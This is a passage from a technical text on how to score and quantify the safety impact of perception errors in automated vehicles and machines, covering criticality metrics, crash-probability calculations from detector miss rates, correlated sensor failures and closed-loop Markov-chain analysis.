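The published figures do not fully agree. The share for phantoms on Argoverse 2 is above the 65 to 93 per cent range. The study also puts up to 84 per cent of missed vehicles on nuScenes in its lowest severity class, but by its own counts no more than 79 per cent fall below the critical threshold. The exact shares are uncertain, but on any of these figures most errors would have required little response from the car.

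Error counts can also be a poor guide to which system is worse. On nuScenes, CenterPoint reported more phantom cars than AB3DMOT, 40,172 against 36,239. But AB3DMOT's phantoms were more persistent and added up to 60,242 m/s of needless braking, against 39,955 m/s for CenterPoint. On Argoverse 2 the order was reversed. BEVFusion had by far the fewest phantoms, but on nuScenes it missed the most vehicles. All three systems reported every detection with a confidence score of at least 0.1. A higher threshold would remove phantoms and add misses, and could change the ranking.

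The new measure adds most for missed objects. Of 3,237 misses that demanded more than 3 m/s² of braking, 42 per cent never had a time to collision below 2 seconds, so a filter set at 2 seconds would have discarded them. Discarding some of them may have been right, because many critical misses were far to the side. For phantoms, False Speed Reduction ranked the errors in nearly the same order as time to collision did, and it mainly adds the duration.

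### Scores that use the car's plan

Kaul and colleagues do not need to know how the car's software plans its path. Planner-centred metrics start from that plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a planner on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds. They run it twice on each scene, once with the true objects and once with the objects that the detector reports. The score is the difference between the two predictions, added up over the time steps:

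PKL = Σ D( p(position given the true objects) ‖ p(position given the detected objects) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A perfect detector scores 0. Missing a car in a nearby car park adds almost nothing to the score because it hardly affects the plan, while a false detection directly ahead adds a lot. When shown scenes on which the planner-centred score and the standard ones disagreed, people sided with the planner-centred score 79 per cent of the time.

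The PKL score varies with the driving situation. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), one detector had an average PKL of 0.77 over all scenes and 0.13 when the car was standing still, although its standard accuracy was almost the same (0.53 and 0.49). But the planner wasn't given the route, so at an intersection it might be unable to determine whether the car was about to turn left or right.

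A large change of plan can also be harmless. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) contrasts a big detour with a much smaller change of path that ends in a collision. A score that measures only the size of the change would rank the detour as worse, so the paper proposes measuring how much worse the error makes the plan by the planner's own standards. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes how engineers calculate PKL for every sample in a dataset and then take the mean and the median. A single fatal error among thousands of samples may barely change either figure.

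### Zones of relevant objects

A simpler method is to draw a zone around the vehicle and count only the errors inside it. *Safe Perception* (2022) leaves out objects that are far away or moving away quickly, because the vehicle cannot hit them in the near future.

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, predict how everything will move during the time the car needs to brake to a stop, plus 10 per cent. They count an undetected object as safety-critical if it would come closer to the car than a set safety distance. A car at 15 m/s that can brake at 7.5 m/s² stops in 2 seconds, so the calculation covers the next 2.2 seconds. If bad weather makes the road slippery and limits braking to 2.5 m/s², the calculation covers 6.6 seconds and includes many more objects.

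Volk and colleagues also estimate how severe the collision would be from the impact speed and the kind of road user. They multiply the detector's score by 0.9 if the collision would have almost no effect, by 0.5 if it could seriously injure someone and by 0 if it would probably kill someone. The braking measures do not account for severity. A missed pedestrian and a missed lorry at the same distance and speed require the same braking, but the pedestrian is far more likely to die. *EPSM* extends the assessment differently, by scoring object detection and lane detection together.

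### Covering the obstacle

A detector can also find an object but put it in the wrong place. Detectors usually mark an object with a box, and the planner may treat the space outside the box as free. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, therefore require the box to cover the whole object as seen from the car and to be no farther away than the object. The box may leave the back of the object uncovered, because the car would hit the front first.

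Their later score multiplies the share of the object that the box covers by a ratio of distances. If a box covers 80 per cent of a vehicle and places it 11 metres away instead of 10, the score is about 0.8 × 10/11 = 0.73. A box that is too large or too close does not lower the score. A detector could therefore get a perfect score by always reporting an obstacle directly in front of the car, but the car would then never move. To prevent this, the researchers combine coverage with an ordinary detection score.

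Emphasising distance can reveal errors that ordinary scores miss. In a 2026 study, Liao and colleagues added roadside cameras to a car's own camera. Standard accuracy from the car's viewpoint rose from 29 to 54 per cent, but a measure that penalises boxes placed too far away rose only from 31 to 43 per cent, about half the gain.

The coverage score does not depend on whether the label is correct. *Perception Simplex* (2022) defends this for collision avoidance, which requires the distance to an obstacle and the line on the road that the car must not cross, but not the type of obstacle. This reasoning fails for a forklift that drives up to boxes to lift them. It also understates the risk for a car that uses the label to predict movement, since a pedestrian labelled as a traffic cone may walk into the car's path.

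### How well the scores track collisions

Engineers use all these scores because they are quicker than tests in which the machine reacts to its own errors. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Schreier, Renz and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate the scores for a detector and three days to test it in a driving simulator. They did both for 16 detectors. The table compares their results with those Liao and colleagues reported in 2026 from an earlier simulation study. Each figure is the absolute correlation with collisions, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

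| Score | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| nuScenes Detection Score, which adds errors in position, size, heading and speed | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Average precision, with near objects counting for more | 0.96 | – |
| Planner-centred, average difference between the paths | 0.77 | – |
| Coverage alone | – | 0.81 |
| Coverage combined with the nuScenes Detection Score | – | 0.93 |

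Coverage alone did only slightly better than the nuScenes Detection Score, so the advantage came from combining them. The planner-centred score did worse than plain accuracy, although Schreier and colleagues tested only one planner and measured differences in metres, not PKL. Giving more weight to near objects worked best in their study. The correlation for mean average precision differs widely between the two studies, so engineers should not assume these figures will hold for another vehicle.

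Liao and colleagues' retraining experiment also supports giving more weight to the near side of an object, since even a more moderate emphasis cut the collision rate by 22.5 per cent. But these were collisions with recorded nuScenes traffic, which could not respond to the car.

A score can also fail to predict driving performance because the systems being compared score too similarly on it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared scores computed from recordings with performance in simulated driving for eight complete driving systems. A combined score for safety and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving performance, but the correlation for its collision component was only 0.45. All eight systems had collision scores between 97.8 and 99.5, so the scores barely distinguished them. The simulator's score also rewarded finishing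 the route, so the result does not show that the collision component is a poor guide to injuries.

### What a recording leaves open

The right threshold depends on the machine. Kaul and colleagues class a miss as safe if it requires less than 2 m/s² of braking, which is comfortable in a car. If the forklift needs 5 metres to stop from 12 km/h without losing its load, it can brake at only about 1.1 m/s². If avoiding a missed person required 1.5 m/s², the car's threshold would class the miss as safe, but the loaded forklift would hit them.

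Whether an object counts as missed also depends on a threshold. The study matches a reported object to a real one if their centres are no more than 2 metres apart. If the detector places a vehicle 2.1 metres from its true position, the vehicle counts as missed and can receive a high score, even though a real car might have coped with the error.

A recording also cannot show how the machine would have reacted. The highest False Speed Reduction in the study is 200 m/s, or 720 km/h, which is more speed than any car could lose. The figure is so high because the recorded car drove on without reacting to the phantom, while the calculation kept adding braking that never took place. A car that reacted would have slowed down or stopped, and what happened next would have depended on the traffic behind it. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using their scores to find errors to investigate, not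 to certify that a car is safe.

The weakness behind a low-scoring error can cause a worse error in another situation. Suppose a forklift's classifier misses a person 30 metres away for five seconds. The error would get a low score because the truck still had plenty of room to stop. But if the classifier missed that person because they were crouching, it may also miss someone crouching 8 metres ahead. Before discarding low-scoring errors, engineers should group them by likely cause and check whether the same cause could produce an error at a shorter distance or a higher speed.

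## Calculating the probability of harm from an error rate

Screening picks out recorded errors that could have been dangerous, but it does not give the probability that a detector's errors will lead to harm. The event tree for the forklift assumed that the classifier persistently misses one person in 1,000. Tests usually measure something else, such as the share of single frames in which a detector misses a person. To calculate the probability of harm from that share, an engineer has to work out how many missed frames would cause an accident and how likely they are to occur together.

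*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this calculation, developed at the University of Waterloo and the car-parts supplier Denso. The method is meant to connect safety claims about whole vehicles with claims about their components. An earlier template for safety arguments lacked this connection. It included a limit of 89 crashes per million miles for a self-driving car and a claim that the car's detector identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of images, but it did not show how the detector's accuracy affected the number of crashes.

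### Hazardous misperception patterns

A hazardous misperception pattern consists of a driving situation and the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. For example, a car waiting at an intersection to turn left across oncoming traffic will crash if it turns when an oncoming vehicle is too close to stop. The car might do so because its detector misses the vehicle for several frames, places it too far away or estimates its speed incorrectly. Engineers use analysis and experiments to find which sequences of errors would make the car turn too early.

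The pattern excludes harmless errors, such as missing a parked car on the far side of the intersection. Fewer missed frames may lead to a crash when an oncoming vehicle is fast than when it is slow, so engineers who want to distinguish levels of severity can define a separate pattern for each range of speeds. For the forklift, the situation might be a person stepping out 8 metres ahead, and the error sequence might be failing to detect that person for 15 to 18 consecutive frames.

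Each pattern has to include every error sequence that could cause a crash in its situation. Engineers can check this by simulating many left turns and looking for crashes that happened without the listed errors. The patterns also must not overlap, because engineers add their probabilities and would otherwise count some crashes twice.

Crashes that fit none of the patterns go into a remainder, which is hard to estimate. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a list of typical crash scenarios that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes in the United States, and basing the remainder on the other 0.6 per cent. But the reported crashes involved human drivers, and a detector may fail in situations that people handle easily.

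### Multiplying three probabilities

For each pattern, the probability of a crash is the product of three others:

P(crash) = P(situation) × P(errors | situation) × P(crash | situation and errors)

The vertical bar means "given that". The situation rate is how often the car meets the situation, such as a left turn with a vehicle approaching. The pattern rate is how often the dangerous error sequence occurs in that situation, and the crash rate is how often the sequence then ends in a crash. Suppose a car meets the left-turn situation 10 times an hour, the error sequence occurs in 1 of 100,000 such turns, and half of these cases end in a crash:

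10 × 0.00001 × 0.5 = 0.00005 crashes an hour

That is one crash in 20,000 hours. To get the total for the car, engineers add the results for all patterns and the remainder.

Engineers can estimate the probability of the situation from traffic data, the probability of the error pattern from tests of the detector, and the probability of a crash from simulated drives with deliberately inserted errors. When developers retrain the detector, they usually need to measure only its error rates again, because the situations and the physics of the car stay the same.

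If nobody has measured the crash rate, engineers can set it to 1, as medical device makers do when a probability is unknown, but this can overstate the danger. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from a car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway. Of these runs, 27.3 per cent ended in a collision, so a crash rate of 1 would have overstated the number of collisions almost fourfold.

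The product also leaves out accidents in which the detector was right but the driving software made a mistake. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* includes both these accidents and those that follow perception errors. In its model, the driving software is at least as likely to fail after a perception error as after a correct detection. But most of the risk comes from failures after correct detections, because perception errors are rare.

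Suppose perception fails on 1 hazard in 10,000 and the software then mishandles half of those cases. If it also mishandles 1 in 1,000 of the hazards it detects correctly, a perfect detector would prevent fewer than 5 per cent of the accidents.

### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues consider a car approaching a stopped vehicle in a small city. Its lidar detector processes 10 frames a second. The car travels at 40 km/h (11.11 m/s) and brakes gently, at 2.01 m/s², to stop 4 metres behind the vehicle. Braking takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames.

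A single missed frame has no effect, because a separate program, the tracker, stores the stopped vehicle's position. After 9 consecutive misses, the tracker loses the vehicle. The car may then stop braking and speed up, as if the road were clear.

The worst moment for this comes when the car is 19.65 metres from the stopped vehicle and has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. If it accelerates at its maximum of 3.02 m/s² for half a second, it reaches 9.4 m/s with 15.3 metres left. Even braking at its maximum of 2.86 m/s², it would need 15.6 metres to stop. The researchers put the exact limit on the acceleration time at 0.48 seconds, which they round up to 5 frames. Losing the vehicle takes 9 frames before that, so the detector has to miss it in at least 14 of the 55 frames to cause a crash.

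The researchers next measure the share of relevant test frames in which the detector misses the vehicle ahead, ignoring mistakes about other objects. The formula printed in the paper appears to have a sign reversed, so it would count the frames without the error. They took their test frames from KITTI, a public collection of drives recorded in and around Karlsruhe, and separated crowded scenes, with more than 10 objects within 40 metres, from ordinary ones.

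To allow for chance, they added a margin to each measured miss rate, based on a 99 per cent confidence interval. They then assumed that each frame is independent of the others and calculated the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames:

P(at least 14 misses) = Σ C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55

Here p is the miss rate for one frame, and C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55.

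| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Share of all scenes, with margin | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the pattern rate | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent because both include a margin. The sum of the two contributions is the upper bound on the pattern rate, 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one approach in 10,000.

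For the situation rate, the researchers assumed an intersection every 500 metres, with a stopped vehicle at each one. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so about 0.0022 of all frames complete such an approach. They set the crash rate to 1:

0.0022 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 1 = 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame

At 40 km/h, the car processes 36,000 frames and passes 80 intersections an hour, so a bound of one crash in 4.5 million frames is about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one every 125 hours. At that rate, the car would hit three stopped vehicles in 15,000 kilometres. The real rate could be much lower because the calculation makes several cautious assumptions, but a bound this high does not show that the detector is safe.

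### What drives the result

Crowded scenes contribute 89 per cent of the pattern rate, although they are rare and the detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in them. This is because the test had only 67 crowded frames. The detector missed the vehicle in 3 of them, and with so few frames the margin more than doubles the miss rate. That raises the probability of 14 misses by a much larger factor.

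Without any margins, the pattern rate would be 5.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 170 times lower, and crowded scenes would contribute less than 1 per cent of it. If the researchers had tested 1,479 crowded frames and found the same miss rate, the bound would have been about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, a ninth of the published figure. Collecting more pictures of crowded streets could therefore improve the result more than a better detector would.

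The published margin for crowded scenes may be too small because the researchers used a normal approximation, which is unreliable with only three misses. An exact calculation at the same confidence level gives an upper limit of about 15.4 per cent instead of 11.0, which raises the bound on the pattern rate to about 1.6 × 10⁻³, 16 times the published value.

How engineers define the dangerous pattern matters just as much. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, reuse the stopped-car case with a camera-based detector and more varied recordings, including snow and night-time scenes. They describe the same tracker and 14 missed frames, but in the calculation they treat each missed frame as hazardous on its own. With a miss rate of 23 per cent, they get 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, which is about 2,300 times the 2021 result and would mean 18 crashes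 an hour.

Most of the difference comes from the change of rule. If every miss counted as a crash, the lidar detector's bound would also rise about 700-fold. The remaining factor of roughly three is due to the camera detector's higher miss rate.

Using the miss rate for one frame as the probability of harm for a whole approach can underestimate the risk, even though it treats every miss as hazardous. If a detector misses 23 per cent of frames independently, it misses at least 14 out of 55 frames in about 40 per cent of approaches.

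### When misses are not independent

The binomial formula assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Salay and colleagues consider this reasonable for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. Similarly, in their left-turn example, rain may disturb the measured position of an oncoming car differently in each frame, but a surface that reflects the sensor's signal badly causes the same problem in every frame. They therefore allow engineers to use a different formula for each condition, although the stopped-car calculation uses the same one for all conditions.

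Suppose the detector always misses 1 car in 1,000, perhaps because of an odd shape. Every approach to such a car contains the dangerous pattern, so the pattern rate is at least 10⁻³, ten times the published bound. At 80 approaches an hour, that means at least 0.08 crashes an hour, or one every 12.5 hours.

The test would hardly reveal this weakness, because only one or two of the 1,479 frames would show a car of this kind, and the overall miss rate would rise by about a tenth of a percentage point. In the extreme case, all the measured misses could come from cars that the detector always misses. The pattern rate would then be about 5 per cent, over 500 times the published bound, but the test result would be the same.

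The calculation also errs in the other direction, overstating the risk because it counts scattered misses. Fourteen isolated misses would never make the tracker lose the vehicle, because it loses a vehicle only after nine misses in a row. If the frames were independent, even a detector with a miss rate of 6.7 per cent would miss 14 consecutive frames in only about one approach in 10¹⁵. Almost all the danger therefore comes from persistent misses, which the independence assumption excludes.

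Errors persist in practice. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, for example, reports a phantom object that stayed ahead of a car for 39 frames.

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, found persistent misses in several detectors at once. They simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h) and needing 25.55 metres to stop. In one clear-weather test, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. At the stopping distance, the five detectors' average confidence in the sign's presence was still close to zero. It passed the researchers' threshold of 0.75 only when the car was less than 13.55 metres away. The car covers the 12 metres between those points in 0.9 seconds, or about nine frames at 10 frames a second.

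A detector's confidence can also drop after it has started to recognise the sign. In rain at night, average confidence rose to about 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 three metres later, and reached the threshold at around 12.55 metres.

The researchers used deliberately difficult scenes and detectors they had not trained specifically for driving, so the results do not show how often a production car would miss a sign.

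### Several sensors and several models

Engineers often add a second detector or sensor to catch the mistakes of the first. If the two fail independently, the probability that both fail is the product of their failure rates, which can be extremely small.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* shows how much this assumption can save. The paper describes the safety work behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. In a simplified example, a car has three different sensors and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of them detect the person. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Zero misses do not prove that a sensor never fails, so the engineers estimate each failure rate cautiously:

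failure rate = (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

This gives 1, 2 and 3 failures in 1,002 encounters. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two of them fail together is:

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to get the same estimate by testing the car as a whole, compared with about 1,000 if they test the sensors separately.

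But the sensors may share weaknesses. According to the paper, radar and lidar can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background. Suppose a pedestrian stands motionless against a wall in one encounter in 1,000, and radar and lidar both miss the person in half of those encounters. The car would then fail to brake in at least 5 in 10,000 encounters, about 45 times the calculated rate. The chance of this joint failure never occurring in the 1,000 test encounters would be 61 per cent.

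The BMW framework therefore includes a search for shared causes. Engineers draw a diagram, called a Bayesian network, with an arrow from each condition to whatever it affects. Rain, for example, has arrows to the distance at which the sensors detect an obstacle and to the grip of the road. The engineers then estimate each effect separately and simulate the combinations. They keep any condition that affects several sensors, even weakly, because it can make them fail together.

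Recent experiments have measured how often different models make the same mistakes. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran five detectors on the same 2,000 images from a driving simulator. The errors included missed objects and false detections. A single detector was wrong on 19.4 per cent of objects on average, and all five were wrong on 4.4 per cent. The extra detectors helped, but if each had an error rate of 19.4 per cent and they failed independently, all five would be wrong on only about 0.03 per cent.

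Combining similar models reduced errors the least. Two versions of the YOLO detector were both wrong on 15.6 per cent of objects, and pairing one of them with FCOS, a detector of a different design, reduced this to 7.8 per cent. With images from five cameras, the same YOLO detector was wrong from every position on 9.7 per cent of objects.

Even the 4.4 per cent is a best case for the five models, since it assumes that the car always uses the detector that is correct. In practice, the car needs a voting rule. When the researchers counted an object only if a majority of the five models detected it, the standard accuracy score was 0.559, compared with 0.522 for a single model and 0.609 with four models.

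Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), who worked for the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, found a similar effect outside driving. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, they trained different kinds of model on the same data and compared their errors. On pictures of common objects, neural networks of similar design made strongly correlated errors, while the correlation between different designs was often weak. Correlated errors were more widespread among language models adapted to classify financial news. The researchers trained on small samples and did not try to make the models accurate, so the exact correlations may not apply to a carefully developed product. The results still give engineers a reason to compare two models' errors before multiplying their error rates.

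Different sensors can also fail together because of a fault elsewhere in the machine. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that sunlight may blind a camera while the radar keeps working, a kind of failure that redundancy handles well. However, a software fault can freeze or delay the sensor data before the car combines them, and a calibration fault can shift the measured positions of objects while each sensor still seems to be working properly.

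A machine can partly account for shared errors by considering several possible interpretations of its observations. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) examines what happens when one cause, such as bad lighting, corrupts several observations at once. In an artificial test, a method that used a single interpretation failed, while a method that kept a set of possible interpretations handled the errors by enlarging the set. The researchers chose how strongly the errors were correlated, so the test does not show how strong the correlation is in real scenes.

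### Generalization error bounds

All these calculations need a cautious error rate to start from. Salay and colleagues measured the error rate on test frames and added a margin. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose using a generalization error bound as well. This is a mathematical limit on how much worse a model can perform on new data than on the data it learned from:

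true error rate ≤ error rate on the training data + f(H, D, δ)

H is the set of models that the training process could have produced, D is the training data, and δ is the probability that the limit does not hold. The added term f is larger if the training process could have produced more models, because one of them may then fit the training data by luck. It usually shrinks as the training data grows. Kaindl and Kramer suggest using the resulting error rate in the hazard analysis of the whole machine and comparing the calculated hazard rate with the tolerable one. If the calculated rate is too high, developers collect more data and train again.

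The difficulty is that the limit can be far too high to be useful. For a limited number of possible models and n independent training images, the simplest version is:

f = √( (ln(number of possible models) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

With 10,000 images and a δ of 1 per cent, f exceeds 3,000 per cent for a neural network with a million adjustable 32-bit numbers, because such a network has so many possible versions. An error rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so this limit doesn't constrain the network's error rate at all. If developers instead test one finished model on 10,000 new images, there is only one model to consider, and the same formula adds just 1.5 percentage points.

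Researchers have found better bounds for neural networks, but Kaindl and Kramer acknowledged in 2020 that the one they considered promising still differed from the measured error by orders of magnitude. They saw a more immediate use for it in choosing between models, since models with a smaller bound also tended to have a smaller measured error.

These bounds also assume that the training data come from the same mix of situations as real use. Kaindl and Kramer want developers to add rare and difficult cases to the training data, but they warn that this can break the assumption. Even a perfect bound on the single-frame error rate would not show whether errors come one at a time or 14 in a row. For a finished detector, a test on new recordings from the intended site is usually a better source for the calculation.

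### Whether such uncertain numbers are useful

A sceptic could object that these results are too uncertain to support any decision. The stopped-car case provides plenty of material for this objection. The table shows what happens to the result under different assumptions about the same detector and the same test:

| Assumption | Pattern rate | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Measured miss rates without margins | 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00005 |
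| Published calculation | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.008 |
| One car in 1,000 is always missed | At least 10⁻³ | At least 0.08 |
| Exact margin for the 67 crowded frames | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 0.13 |
| All misses come from cars that are always missed | 0.05 | 4 |

The highest figure is more than 80,000 times the lowest. An engineer who wanted to approve the detector could choose assumptions that give a low number, and a manager who saw only "2.20 × 10⁻⁷" might mistake it for a precise measurement. The calculation also covers only one pattern, and Salay and colleagues leave the remainder unknown.

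The best defence of the table is that it shows the engineer what to investigate. If only half of the intersections had a stopped vehicle, the result would fall by half. If the crash rate were 27 per cent instead of 100, the result would fall by a factor of less than four. But the way misses cluster can change the result by a factor of hundreds or more. The engineer should therefore find out whether the detector keeps missing the same cars before spending time on better traffic statistics.

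The BMW framework uses sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs to see how much each one affects the result. In an example with simplified figures, another vehicle partly blocks the lane about once every 50 hours. A simulation of 100,000 such encounters gives a probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter that someone suffers an injury of at least the middle of three severity levels. That equals 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ injuries an hour, about ten times the permitted total.

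The analysis showed that the risk depended mainly on the car's speed, and that more precise brake control would hardly help. Lowering the system's top speed would have made it much less useful. But the other vehicle usually moved into the car's lane because traffic in its own lane had slowed down, so the engineers limited how much faster the car could drive than that traffic, which brought the risk within the limit. They could have found this solution without knowing the exact risk, as long as the simulation was right about which factors affected the risk most.

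Under the framework, engineers should start with cautious assumptions, find which contribute most to the estimated risk, and replace only those with better data. They are also warned that an assumption that seems cautious does not always lead to a cautious result. For example, an engineer who treats rain and road grip as unrelated can underestimate the risk even with pessimistic assumptions about each.

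Sensitivity analysis can only test the factors that engineers have included in the model. If the stopped-car model left out unusual cars, varying the miss rate would never reveal the danger they pose.

For the stopped car, the engineer could avoid the independence assumption by running the detector and the tracker on recordings of whole approaches, instead of counting single frames, and checking how often the dangerous pattern occurs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it occurs in fewer than one approach in 10,000, the engineer needs about 30,000 approaches without a single case. At 80 an hour, that is 375 hours of driving, which a small test fleet could record in a few weeks. The recordings would have to include many different vehicles, since approaches to the same few models could not reveal an unusual vehicle that the detector always misses.

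## Testing errors while the machine reacts to them

Even recordings of whole approaches cannot show how a machine would react to its own errors. To study this, engineers need a closed-loop test, in which the system's output changes its next inputs.

A machine that has already reacted to correct output can tolerate a longer error afterwards. Suppose someone steps out 8 metres ahead of the forklift at 12 km/h, and the truck needs 2.5 metres to brake. If the classifier misses the person from the start, it has to detect them within 1.65 seconds for the truck to stop in time. If it instead detects them immediately and loses them after the truck has braked for half a second, the truck has slowed to 8 km/h and has 6.6 metres left. Even if it continues at that speed, it can go another 2.5 seconds before it has to brake again, which is about 50% longer than in the first case.

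Feedback can also make things worse. If the software speeds the truck up whenever the floor looks clear, the truck soon loses the benefit of having braked. A long enough run of misses brings it so close to the obstacle that a correct label no longer helps. An error count doesn't show whether the errors came before or after the braking, so engineers have to work out how the machine moves between outputs.

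### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

One way to do this is with a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of moving to each possible next state depends only on the current state. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) builds such a chain from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a classifier gives each label to each true class.

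Their example is a car approaching a pedestrian on the pavement. The road has 65 cells, and the car has to stop in cell 56, just before the pedestrian. Its speed can change by at most one cell per step. The classifier labels the pedestrian anew at every step, and the car acts on the latest label:

| Label given to the pedestrian | Probability | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | Slows down to stop in cell 56 |
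| Other object | 2/15 | Slows down to one cell per step and keeps rolling |
| Nothing there | 3/15 | Speeds up to its maximum |

For each combination of position and speed, the engineer works out where each label would take the car, and gives that move the label's probability:

P(state → next state) = sum of P(label | true class) over all labels that lead to the next state

A program called a model checker then adds up the probabilities of all the paths on which the car stops where it should.

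If the car starts in cell 1 at ten cells per step, it needs 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells to stop, so it has to slow down at every step. "Other object" is good enough for the first nine steps because it also makes the car slow down, but the tenth label has to be "pedestrian":

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089

The car therefore stops correctly only 9 per cent of the time (the paper prints 0.895, apparently with the decimal point in the wrong place). A car that never exceeds one cell per step can stop within a single step, so labelling the pedestrian an object does no harm in the first nine steps, and only the tenth label matters. With the same classifier, this car stops correctly 67 per cent of the time.

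Badithela and colleagues also varied precision and recall. With higher recall and lower precision, the car stopped more reliably for a pedestrian, but it also stopped more often when nobody was there. Maximising either measure alone could not satisfy both requirements.

The multiplication assumes that errors at successive steps are independent once the true state is known. If the classifier instead gave each pedestrian one label and kept it at every step, the confusion matrix would be the same, but the fast car would stop correctly 67 per cent of the time instead of 9, because it needs ten good labels in a row. For a machine that needs only one good label in ten, persistent errors are more dangerous than independent ones, as they were for the car approaching a stopped vehicle. An engineer therefore can't tell whether assuming independence is cautious or optimistic without knowing how many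 good labels the machine needs.

### An aircraft that follows a centre line

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. A controller then steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead. The system fails if the aircraft gets more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

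The researchers divided the position into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and the heading into three. On 11,108 images, TaxiNet chose the correct position band 62 per cent of the time and the correct heading band 70 per cent. These figures don't measure how often the aircraft would fail. The published model contains enough detail to work out the first steps by hand.

The aircraft starts on the centre line and points straight ahead. In this state, TaxiNet gives the following labels:

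| | Left | Centre or straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1.0% | 84.2% | 14.8% |
| Heading | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |

The controller steers against whatever deviation TaxiNet reports. It goes straight if TaxiNet reports no deviation, or two that cancel out, such as a position to the right of the line with a heading to the left. The model treats the errors in position and heading as independent, so the probability of a wrong turn to the right is:

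0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) ≈ 0.266

The first product covers an aircraft that seems to be on the line but pointing left, and the second covers one that seems to be left of the line and pointing straight or left. A similar calculation gives 0.121 for a wrong turn to the left. The first action is therefore wrong about 39 per cent of the time, but the aircraft can't pass either limit because a single turn moves it by only one band.

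After a wrong right turn, the aircraft is right of the line and points to the right. Another right turn would take it past 35 degrees. For that to happen, TaxiNet usually has to place it on the line (33.9 per cent) and report that it points left (10.7 per cent). With a few rarer combinations, the probability is 3.7 per cent:

0.266 × 0.037 ≈ 0.01

About 1 per cent of runs therefore pass the heading limit by the second step. The controller steers left after the wrong turn and straightens the aircraft in 76 per cent of cases, although TaxiNet gets both labels right only 34 per cent of the time. Many wrong labels still lead to the right action. For example, if TaxiNet correctly places the aircraft to the right of the line but reports its heading as straight, the controller still steers left.

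A wrong left turn is much less dangerous than a wrong right turn. TaxiNet recognises a heading to the left 96 per cent of the time, and it never mistook one for a heading to the right in 2,101 images. The chance of a second wrong left turn is below 0.01 per cent, hundreds of times lower than the chance of a second wrong right turn. The harm from the first error depends on how well the network recognises the position that error leads to.

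Leaving the taxiway takes at least three steps. The most likely way is to turn right and then go straight twice, which happens in about 0.9 per cent of runs.

These percentages are better for comparing errors than for predicting what a real aircraft would do. In the model, one command shifts the aircraft by a whole band, while a real aircraft turns gradually. The result also assumes that errors at successive steps are independent. The 3.7 per cent is an average over all the images, and if the same poor light caused both wrong turns, up to 3.7 per cent of runs could pass the heading limit by the second step, instead of 1 per cent, even though the confusion matrix would be the same.

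### Rejecting doubtful images

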